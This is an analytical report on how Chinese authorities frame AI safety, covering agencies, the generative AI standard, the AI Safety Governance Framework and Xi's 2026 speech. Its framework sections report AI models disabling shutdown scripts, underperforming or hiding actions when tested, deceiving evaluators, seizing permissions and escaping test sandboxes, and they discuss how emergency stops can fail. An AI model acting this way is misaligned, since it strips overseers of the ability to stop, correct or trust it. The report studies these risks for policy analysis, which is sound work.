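# China's AI safety concerns and its government's plans: what is known and what is not

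## Who speaks for China on AI safety, and how much their words bind

China has several of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and its government has regulated AI services since 2021, starting with rules on the algorithms that recommend content to internet users. For the first few years, officials focused mainly on what these systems showed the public. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) recounts how their concerns have since widened. In July 2024, at a meeting to set policy for the next five years, the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's inner leadership, held a study session on AI, and the official readout warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In July 2026 Xi Jinping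 spoke publicly about a loss of control over AI.

These statements do not make clear what exactly worries the Chinese authorities about AI, or what they will do about it, especially to the companies that build it.

### One word for safety and security

Identifying who speaks for China on AI safety is hard partly because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety from accidents and security against attack or subversion. English translators have to make a choice between the two that Chinese writers can leave open.

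The Chinese word 安全 can mean "safety" or "security", and the choice affects how English readers understand a 2025 national standard for generative AI services (services that produce text, images, audio or video on request). The standard's title contains the phrase 安全基本要求, which the Chinese drafters translated as "basic security requirements". *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses "safety" because, according to the translators' note, the drafters mainly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind, not deliberate abuse or sabotage. That reading is defensible but not obviously right, since the first item on the drafters' list of risks is incitement to subvert state power.

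An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be thinking of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, a hacker, a dissident, or a system that nobody can switch off, and the Chinese wording is the same in each case. The word that often goes with it, *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), is also ambiguous. It can mean that engineers control the technology, that the party does, or that no foreign supplier can cut it off. In a DigiChina *Forum* discussion of Xi's July 2026 speech, one specialist noted that Xi's wording could refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

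### The leadership and the ministries

Xi and the Politburo set the direction, but responsibility for AI is divided even near the top. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on talks between the United States and China, identifies two members of the Politburo's Standing Committee as central. Cai Qi, in effect Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission that oversees the internet regulator, so the regulator's warnings probably reach the top quickly. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning, innovation and science, which puts AI development under him.

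The State Council is China's cabinet, and the ministries under it carry out most of its work. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data and public AI services, has the most direct power over AI companies. Zhuang Rongwen has led it since 2018 and is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. The CAC guides TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which writes most of the technical documents on AI safety. These include the AI Safety Governance Framework, the nearest thing China has to an official list of AI's dangers.

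The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the industry and sets technical standards for it. Its research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), also tests models, though not as an inspector. CAICT invites companies to register, then issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

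Other ministries hold narrower powers:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning commission, steers investment and computing infrastructure. It has gained influence over AI policy, but model safety is not its main business.
- The commerce ministry (MOFCOM) runs export controls, though higher-ranking bodies can step in when a case is sensitive.
- The Ministry of State Security (MSS) handles intelligence and threats to the state. Its minister, Chen Yixin, called in September 2026 for the swift creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks, as reported in China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).
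- The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, enforces network security inside companies.
- The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad. It lacks the technical staff, the rank and the budget to direct any of the others.

Asia Society finds that, throughout this arrangement, the expertise to evaluate advanced models and the authority to give orders belong to different people. No single body both specialises in the risks of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time) and has power across content, industry and national security. If a Chinese diplomat makes a promise about AI testing, other agencies would therefore have to carry it out.

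### The experts around CnAISDA

A group of scientists and former officials talks about AI catastrophe more bluntly than the ministries do. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people do nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The group also includes Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University who advises the State Council, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

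These people are the public faces of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Singer and colleagues trace its origin to November 2023, when Britain and the United States announced government institutes for AI safety and some Chinese experts began to want a counterpart. Panellists at a Beijing conference took up the idea in June 2024, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role for months. None won outright, and the association that launched in Paris in February 2025 is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT.

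CnAISDA can represent China in conversations with foreign institutes and advise the government. It cannot license a model or block a release, and it does not test models itself, though several of its members do. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than a hundred people. Fu Ying says it has government support, but it is unclear which part of the government provides it. Singer and colleagues mention the NDRC as a possibility. The word "safety" comes before "development" in CnAISDA's English name and after it in the Chinese name.

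The members' personal standing may matter more than the association itself. An analyst told the China Media Project that Yao is one of the computer scientists officials listen to most. The same analyst said "we don't really know" what the leaders themselves understand about AI.

### From law to comment

A statement's author is one guide to its weight, and its legal form is another. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, sorted Chinese AI policy into layers that run from binding regulations to voluntary measures. Ng works at Concordia AI, a safety and governance group in Beijing and Singapore that also advises and advocates. Spelled out further, the order looks like this:

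| Kind of document | Who issues it | What it obliges |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature | Everyone within its scope. China has laws on cybersecurity and data, but no general AI law |
| Department rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Companies within its scope |
| Mandatory national standard | The state standards authorities | Companies within its scope, on technical detail |
| Recommended national standard | The same authorities | Nobody directly, unless a rule or a regulator relies on it |
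| Framework or guidance | TC260 and similar bodies | Nobody, but it shows which standards may follow |
| Speech or readout | Xi, the Politburo, ministers | Officials, who must respond to it; no company |
| Expert comment | Scholars, institutes, CnAISDA | Nobody |

*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, covers two documents that differ greatly in how much they bind companies. The CAC and four other agencies issued a rule in April 2026 on human-like AI services such as digital companions, and companies have had to follow it since 15 July. The other document, a TC260 research report on the dangers of AI agents, places no obligations on companies.

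A statement's political weight can differ from its legal force. A speech by Xi can prompt several ministries to start drafting policy, while a scholar's proposed statute may go unread. The line between binding and voluntary is also less clear than it looks in the table, as the main rule on generative AI shows.

### What a company must already do

That rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and several ministries issued in July 2023. It is a department rule based on the existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information, and Article 1 lists national security and the public interest among its purposes (English text in AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*).

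The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. The draft would have made every provider apply to the CAC for a security assessment before launch. Article 17 of the final text limits this duty to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023), whose providers must also file their algorithms with the regulator. This test reflects the rule's purpose. It covers services that can sway or organise people, regardless of the computing power behind the model or its skill at tasks such as finding software flaws.

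The measures contain no pass marks. TC260 supplied those in a technical document of February 2024. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, in AGORA's text, requires providers who file to assess themselves against it and submit the report. The state standards authorities turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but its introduction says that it supports filing, and companies have to file to launch a chatbot in China, so few can treat it as optional.

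The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Violations of "socialist core values" come first, with eight entries ranging from subversion and separatism to pornography and false information. Discrimination has nine entries, commercial violations such as theft of trade secrets have five, and violations of other people's rights have seven. The last group has two entries, inaccuracy and unreliability, which concern services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

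A provider has to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that covers all 31 risks, and refresh it every month. It needs two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The assessment then works with these thresholds:

| What the testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
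| Training data, by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand, 1,000 by software | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

Because of the last line, a developer cannot pass by training the model to refuse every political question. The questions the model should answer include ones on China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, and it has to discuss those subjects acceptably.

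None of the 31 entries mentions help with a cyberattack or biological weapon, or a system that resists correction. A tester could perhaps fit the first two under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit, but the third has no obvious place. The filing duty also applies only to services offered to the public, so it does not cover a model that a company trains and uses only in its own laboratory, however capable the model is.

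It is uncertain how strictly anyone enforces all this. CSET doubts that the more stringent requirements can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. Some of those companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, also helped draft the standard.

### Four readings of the same talk

Observers explain Chinese statements on AI safety in at least four ways, and each explanation leads to different expectations.

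If the leaders fear accidents and catastrophe, much as Yao does, one would expect them to fund tests of dangerous capabilities, set thresholds at which a developer must stop, and hold back a Chinese model even when a Chinese company would lose its lead. But they could fear these outcomes without being alarmed. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes policymakers who largely see AI as powerful but governable, and officials with that outlook would monitor AI development rather than halt it.

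The talk of AI safety may instead be about protecting party rule. If so, regulation would fall hardest on services that reach the public, political content would come first in every test, and the propaganda system would keep some control over the regulator. The 2023 measures and their standard fit this closely. Singer and colleagues themselves say the motive behind the early rules was "content security", the protection of the party's managed information environment.

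A third explanation is defence against foreign technology. Officials with this motive would warn about American models more than Chinese ones, push companies towards domestic chips and software, and treat access to advanced AI as a matter of national strength. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological advancement.

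The remaining motive is international standing. A government seeking it would launch initiatives, conferences and new organisations, make generous offers to poorer countries, and impose few duties on companies at home. Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA probably mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions. In July 2026 China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), the aim was to shape the governance of technology outside the United Nations system.

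The four concerns are compatible, and one official can hold all of them. The CAC can worry about dissent, the MSS about American software, the foreign ministry about prestige and Yao about extinction, and all of them can sign a document that calls for AI *anquan*. Most public statements are therefore weak evidence of which concern motivates them, because they fit all four.

Decisions that force the government to choose between its concerns are more useful. Suppose a Chinese company builds a model that repeats the party line perfectly, runs on domestic chips, is popular across the developing world and can help people make a pathogen. Fear of catastrophe would be the government's only strong reason to hold it back.

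### Is safe AI just obedient AI?

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, makes the sharpest case for the political reading. In 2025 he disputed the view of Sheehan and others that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety were converging. Their evidence included a December 2024 pledge by 17 Chinese companies to test their models for safety. Colville pointed out that ten of those companies had also contributed to the national standard, which puts core socialist values at the top of its list. He thinks the standard shows what the companies meant by "safety" when they signed the pledge.

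Colville also examined a set of sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard and produced partly by a body that was important in drafting the standard. The set classes advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and Uyghur cultural preservation as "undermining national unity". He then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's R1 named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, along with official initiatives.

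One question put to three models is more an illustration than a measurement. Colville also places the CAC directly under the Propaganda Department, whereas Asia Society puts it under the party's cyberspace commission, with Zhuang as the link between the two. Neither point undermines his main argument, which rests on the text of the standard. The later *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from Human Rights in China (HRIC), also supports him, citing research that found political requirements increasingly embedded in the country's technical standards for generative AI.

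The argument accounts less well for everything that *anquan* now covers. The government can police speech and also worry about accidents, and since early 2026 official bodies have included frontier risks in their work. In February CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. In March TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who called at its first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". By September AI Safety in China was reporting in a headline that the AI regulator had flagged loss of control and risks from combining AI with biology.

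None of these steps has much legal force. CAICT's tests are voluntary, and the categories it announced for the first half of 2026 cover only part of the new benchmark. AI Safety in China noted that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that advanced AI might escape control, but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. Colville is right about the standard that decides whether a chatbot may launch, but his opponents have a stronger case on the voluntary tests and working groups, where officials have begun to deal with the dangers that worry Yao.

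## The AI Safety Governance Framework and its account of loss of control

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official list of what Chinese regulators and their advisers think could go wrong with AI. TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each time during the country's annual cybersecurity week. Companies do not have to follow any version. The framework is useful as evidence mainly because TC260 has revised the same list every year, so readers can see which worries have grown.

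Many people outside the committee help draft the framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors to 2.0, alongside leading laboratories, universities and state technical bodies. TC260 worked on 3.0 under the CAC's guidance with the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the CAC, research institutes and companies, according to the release notice on the Xinhua news agency's website (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). The framework is therefore closer to a consensus of regulators, scientists and industry than to an order from the top.

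The framework groups risks by where they arise. Intrinsic risks lie in the models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Application risks come from the way people use AI. Derivative risks, a class added in version 2.0, are AI's wider effects on society, the environment and ethics, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. The official English translation in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses "inherent" for intrinsic, and both "secondary" and "derivative" for derivative.

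### Three versions of the list

Geopolitechs' blog post *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual". Version 2.0 keeps the structure of 1.0 and adds detail, as SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, also found in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. It divides the risks more finely, adds a way of grading them, and includes more than 30 instructions for the people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI systems. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 focuses more on agents because models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

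| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | In an extreme case, AI gains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same, possibly after a sudden "leap" in intelligence; a new principle of preventing loss of control | Models that already deceive testers or resist shutdown; AI that improves itself; escape from human control remains on the list, as a derivative risk |
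| CBRN and cyber misuse | Malicious actors may gain knowledge of nuclear or biochemical weapons | Extremists and terrorists may acquire knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons | A separate category for cyberattacks, including attacks that agents start themselves; a call for research on shared rules for catastrophic risks |
| Open-weight models | No developed discussion | Defects spread to the models that users build on them; criminals can train malicious models more easily | Users can remove the safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
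| Agents | No category of their own | No category of their own, though their arrival helped prompt the revision | Their own category of risks, and an appendix on managing them |
| Jobs | A vague line about changing views of employment | A significant fall in demand for traditional labour | Effects on the structure of society, among the derivative risks |

Wen credits version 2.0 with adding derivative risks such as challenges to employment. Version 1.0 had already mentioned in passing that AI was transforming "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". Sheehan and Singer point out that version 2.0 was the first to state plainly that labour loses value as a factor of production.

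Version 2.0 is also more specific about weapons. It warns that extremists might obtain dangerous knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that a modern model inevitably learns dual-use knowledge in training, meaning knowledge that serves both legitimate research and weapons.

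Version 3.0 puts cyberattacks in a separate category. TC260 expects attackers to carry out complex operations by giving a model instructions in ordinary language. Conventional defences, which look for known samples and apply fixed rules, may then suffer "structural failure". TC260 also says that uneven progress in AI upsets the balance of cyber capability. This reads like a worry about foreigners with better models, although it names no country.

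Framework 2.0 lists only the dangers of open-weight models, and Sheehan and Singer call it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the subject. Framework 3.0 compares the weaknesses of open and closed models. The company behind a closed model designs its safeguards alone, outsiders can hardly audit them, and users cannot adjust them. With an open model, anyone can weaken or remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot send a repair to every copy. Both descriptions are accurate, though the comparison also suits Chinese industry, since leading Chinese developers publish their weights and their main American rivals do not.

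In 3.0, TC260 includes among the intrinsic risks of computing equipment the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software and services. This is an odd classification, since the danger comes from foreign trade policy and has little to do with how AI works. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary on the Korean news site OhmyNews, treats the clause as the most notable in the document. It contrasts American worries about technology escaping human beings with the Chinese authorities' worries about technology escaping the order of state and society. 3.0 also contains plenty about AI escaping human beings, so the contrast is too neat. But the clause does show that TC260 counts dependence on American suppliers as an AI *anquan* problem, on the same list as models that deceive their testers.

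### How the passage on loss of control changed

Version 1.0 of the framework lists loss of control last among the ethical risks, which it classes as application risks. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* summarizes the risk described there as AI that obtains resources, replicates itself and seeks power. The framework ties this to the AI becoming self-aware, though nobody had yet seen such a system.

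Version 2.0 of the framework keeps the passage and adds that intelligence might rise in a sudden "leap", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The addition matters because a leap, unlike gradual progress, would not give regulators time to notice a problem and write a standard for it. In the year before the revision, developers released high-performance reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. China Daily listed these models among the breakthroughs that prompted the new version.

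Version 2.0 also added a governing principle, which the official translation of 3.0 renders as "ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". Loss of control had been one entry near the end of a long list, and now it was also part of one of the few principles that govern the whole document. An appendix on trustworthy AI put human control first and said that people must keep the final decision at critical stages.

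The largest change came in version 3.0, which no longer treats loss of control as only a forecast. In the preface, TC260 says AI is already showing signs of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems and progress accelerates as a result. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the pace and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and manage.

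The drafters then added an entry on "behaviour that deviates from expectations" to the intrinsic risks of models. A model trying to complete a task may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box beside the entry gives cases from industry reports:

- Some models, after a user ordered them to shut down, rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
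- Some models worked out that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done.
- Some models broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside it.

TC260 names no model or company and takes its cases from other people's reports, so the box provides little evidence of what Chinese testers have found themselves. Its explanation of the behaviour is still a real change from version 1.0. According to the framework, the models are pursuing a task that someone gave them, and the shutdown order or the limits of the test environment get in the way. This requires no self-awareness or desire for power. The AI Safety Governance Framework explains autonomous cyberattacks in the same way: an agent with a legitimate goal oversteps the rules, forms the intention to attack and carries the attack out.

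Treating loss of control as a technical fault makes it much easier to regulate, because a tester can order a model to stop and see whether it does. There is no comparable test for self-awareness or for a sudden leap in intelligence that has not happened yet.

The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), is hard to interpret. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, finds no established definition of the word as applied to AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes two senses: a machine fails to work according to its rules or its owner's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. An agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control in the first sense but not the second if its owner can still switch it off.

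The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 uses *shikong* (loss of control) for several dangers. A passage on robots warns that a single unit going out of control in a warehouse or a fleet of driverless vehicles could start a chain of accidents. The principle of preventing loss of control refers to the behaviour of agents, and the introduction to the risks still mentions AI that escapes human control altogether. A Chinese official who promises to prevent *shikong* may mean any of these, and a promise to prevent robot accidents is much easier to keep than the others.

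### From a risk to a remedy

Version 3.0 of the framework first sets out the intrinsic, application and derivative risks, then offers technical countermeasures for each class in the same order. A further part covers governance: laws and standards, testing, and "sandboxes" in which companies can try out new products under supervision, with some tolerance for mistakes. The framework then gives instructions for developers, for the organisations that deploy and operate AI, and for its users.

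Version 2.0 of the framework introduced three factors for grading an AI system: how intelligent it is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. In version 3.0, TC260 keeps all three and asks regulators to match the countermeasures to the grade. OhmyNews describes a scale of five levels, with detailed rules for each industry to follow. The framework gives the grading method to the regulators of each sector and does not itself set requirements for, say, a hospital or a bank.

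Suppose a power company wants an AI agent to balance a province's electricity supply. To maintain supply, the agent might give itself permissions it should not have and start changing systems outside its remit. Under the instructions in 2.0, the developer would keep earlier versions so that engineers could roll the agent back, the power company would check outside tools for vulnerabilities before connecting them, and the operators would log what the agent does. Under the appendix on agents in 3.0, as OhmyNews describes it, the company would also give the agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk operations, and, when retiring the agent, withdraw its credentials and end any processes still running.

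If all this fails, the operators need a way to stop the agent. Framework 2.0 proposes "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". The agent's grade would presumably be high, since it acts quite independently, in critical infrastructure, for millions of people. The energy regulator could then set requirements based on the grade. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies said that the company should assess itself, a third party should verify the result, and the regulator should review a sample.

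For the power company this is a sensible scheme. It works less well for the dangers that the drafters have added since 2024.

The emergency stop is a weak point because it helps only if the system cannot interfere with it, and the cases in version 3.0 include models that disabled their own shutdown scripts. Engineers can put the switch where the model cannot reach it, such as in the power supply or in separate hardware, but that becomes difficult once an agent has access to many machines. If a model had copied itself elsewhere, a possibility the framework has included since version 1.0, stopping the original would not be enough.

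Grading has a different gap. Two of its three factors, purpose and scale of use, describe a system that is already in use. A new frontier model inside a developer's laboratory has no customers and no application, so it could receive a modest grade however capable it is. Yet the break-outs that the Framework describes happened during testing. The filing rules for chatbots have the same gap, because they apply only to services for the public. A regulator could correct the grading by giving the level of intelligence enough weight to outrank the other two factors.

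Framework 2.0's remedy for open-weight models was even weaker. It warned that criminals could misuse these models, but proposed only that the "assessment of security flaws propagation" from them "should be strengthened". Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying. The proposal addresses accidental defects that pass from one model to the next, but not the deliberate removal of safeguards.

Framework 2.0 says developers should keep sensitive material about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training data. This is a concrete measure that developers could start on immediately. But the framework also warns about models that look up documents as they answer, and clean training data does not prevent a model from finding a dangerous document later.

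Good enough testing could make up for some of these weaknesses, but Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's own technical centre, suggested in the 央广网 report that China does not have it yet. Wang said the country urgently needs routine professional testing for polluted training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails, the mechanisms that keep it from doing harm. This is a large gap for an official to admit in the week of the launch, because guardrails are the main protection against nearly every misuse on the list.

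### Different weights for the same risk

People close to the framework disagree about how much loss of control matters, or at least they emphasise very different things.

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote a commentary on 2.0 for the CAC's website. According to China Daily, he saw a "major leap" in the logic of governance, from preventing risks in general to keeping technology under human control. He described the framework as protecting national security, social stability and "the long-term survival of humanity". In a similar explainer, Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, counted the entry of existential risk into policy thinking among the most important changes in 2.0.

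Neither man speaks for the government. But the CAC chose to publish Wang Yingchun's commentary, and expert explainers like it help Chinese officials and companies understand what a new document is for. TC260 uses similar wording in 3.0 itself, asking for prompt action on risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security and "human survival and development".

CAICT is less concerned about loss of control in its report on AI safety governance for 2025, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). According to Concordia AI, CAICT's analysts rank the risk a medium-to-low priority because they do not expect it soon.

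The report's purpose helps to explain its ranking. The preface says that industry needs a systematic plan of action, and the report aims to build a "safety core" into the "flywheel" of innovation and adoption that the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025 is meant to start. A company with a limited safety budget will reasonably deal first with the leaks and faults it meets every week. But ranking risks by likelihood can mislead, because a small chance of a catastrophe can deserve more attention than a near-certain nuisance. The ranking also relies on loss of control being a distant danger, an assumption that may have become outdated within the year. CAICT published the report in January 2026, eight months before TC260 listed models that had resisted shutdown and broken out of their test environments.

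Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, speaks with more authority than any of them. At a press conference on 1 September 2026, Wang named five challenges, which Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* lists as flaws in the technology, control over models, agents, misuse, and "technological hegemony". Wang said recent incidents at several large technology companies had shown that advanced models could get out of control, and that during safety tests some models had bypassed their sandboxes (sealed test environments) and gained access to production systems.

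Wang Lihong's remarks differ from Wang Yingchun's in that they raised loss of control together with the ability of frontier models to find software vulnerabilities, which in the official's view has overturned the usual logic of cyber defence. The concern is about a model breaking into computers rather than about human survival. Someone who works in cybersecurity would see it this way, and the CAC can act on a break-in with the powers and staff it already has.

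Concordia AI's headline about AI and biology came from the same press conference, but the remark is milder in the Global Times account than the headline suggests. Wang Lihong said that AI lowers the barriers to entry in ethically sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, and that this could lead to more violations of research ethics. That description fits unauthorised embryo editing better than a terrorist attack with a pathogen. Framework 2.0 had already covered ethical risks in biology and genetics, in a separate passage from the one on weapons, and Wang Lihong's comment on falling demand for traditional labour also follows its text closely.

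Much of the press conference therefore repeated the existing list. The sandbox escapes were new, and version 3.0 of the framework included them two weeks later. This suggests that real incidents have done more than philosophical argument to make loss of control a higher priority for the regulator. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told reporters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them. The three Chinese assessments discussed here also differ in how they frame and rank the risks.

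### What a place on the list is worth

Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and consider how the party ranks them a key open question. Adding a risk is easy because the drafters can list deception, bioweapons or unemployment without taking anything away from another entry, and no company has to change a product as a result.

The framework does sometimes lead to rules. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, took effect within the year. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Wen expects regulators to use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they oversee AI products, even though it is not mandatory. Geopolitechs sees the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence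 while holding back from new binding laws.

The order in which risks become subject to rules is more informative than the list of risks. Labelling rules came early, and they serve information control, which has driven China's binding AI rules from the start. Agents may be next, since officials have begun to draft a mandatory standard for their safety. If that standard specifies how developers should prove that an agent will stop when ordered to, the law will cover loss of control in its narrower sense. There are no reports of a similar standard being prepared for models that might one day copy themselves and seek power.

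Foreign audiences are another reason to publish a long list. TC260 issues an English translation with each version. On 15 September 2026, the day after 3.0 was released, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited the framework when reporters asked about American researchers who fear that AI could kill everyone (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks*, 2026). Sheehan and Singer nevertheless judged that 2.0 was mainly for domestic use, because the CAC had launched it at a domestic event a week before a United Nations meeting where China promoted a different AI initiative, and because 1.0 had already led to domestic standards. Their argument is persuasive for 2.0, and the diplomatic use of 3.0 does not contradict it, since a document written for Chinese agencies can also be useful in diplomacy.

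The AI Safety Governance Framework comes closest to stating a priority in the opening lines of its principles, where TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and, in the same sentence, makes preventing risk the "starting point" and the goal of the work. An official could quote that sentence to justify either approving a doubtful model or stopping it. The framework shows that Chinese regulators know a model may deceive its testers or refuse to shut down, but not whether they would make a Chinese company delay a release for that reason, because a risk can be listed without anyone having to give anything up.

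## Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech on keeping AI under human control

Xi Jinping can tell the ministries which AI risks to put first, whereas TC260 can list the risks but has no such authority. On 17 July 2026 he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, an annual trade fair and policy meeting, with a speech about human control over AI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) notes that it was his first keynote in the event's nine years. Outsiders had mostly seen summaries of what he tells his colleagues about AI, so having the full text of this speech in both Chinese and English is unusually useful.

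### What Xi told the conference

In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four points, in order, on openness and growth, risk, the diversity of civilisations, and global governance.

Xi asked countries to take seriously AI's "inherent and secondary risks", the terms that TC260 also uses for intrinsic and derivative risks. He called for laws and regulations, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control at all times. He then criticized other governments, urging countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named none, but the people Alvin Graylin spoke to at the conference said their main grievance was American export controls and blacklists.

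Xi used the Chinese term for loss of control (失控) once, near the end of the speech, when he called for better measures to prevent it. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

In the bilingual text from Yunnan province's foreign affairs office, the official English translation changes the emphasis in places. In Chinese, Xi said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against loss of control, and the more exactly they must judge how far regulation should go. In English, the measures need "constant" refinement and oversight should be "precise and effective". This weakens both the link to speed and the hint that regulators can go too far.

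The English and Chinese texts differ more on China's own policy. In the English, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", while in the Chinese it gives development and *anquan* equal weight. A foreign delegate reading the English could easily think safety ranked higher than a Chinese official reading the original would.

Xi was enthusiastic about AI development. He called AI a "rare, historic opportunity", put the core industries of China's "smart economy" at over 1 trillion yuan, and encouraged open source. He did not mention that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, although TC260 had warned the year before about criminal misuse of such models.

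### The same formula for three audiences

Xi had spoken about dangerous technology twice before that year.

| Occasion in 2026 | Audience | Place of the risk passage | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January, Politburo study session on "future industries" | The Politburo, in private | Last of five points | "Technology going out of control" (技术失控), beside ethical lapses and misuse of data |
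| 8 July, national science and technology meeting | About 4,300 people, mainly officials and scientists | Last of six points | AI and other technologies should be "safe and controllable"; no mention of loss of control |
| 17 July, World AI Conference | Foreign leaders, delegates and the public | Second of four points | AI always under human control; measures against loss of control |

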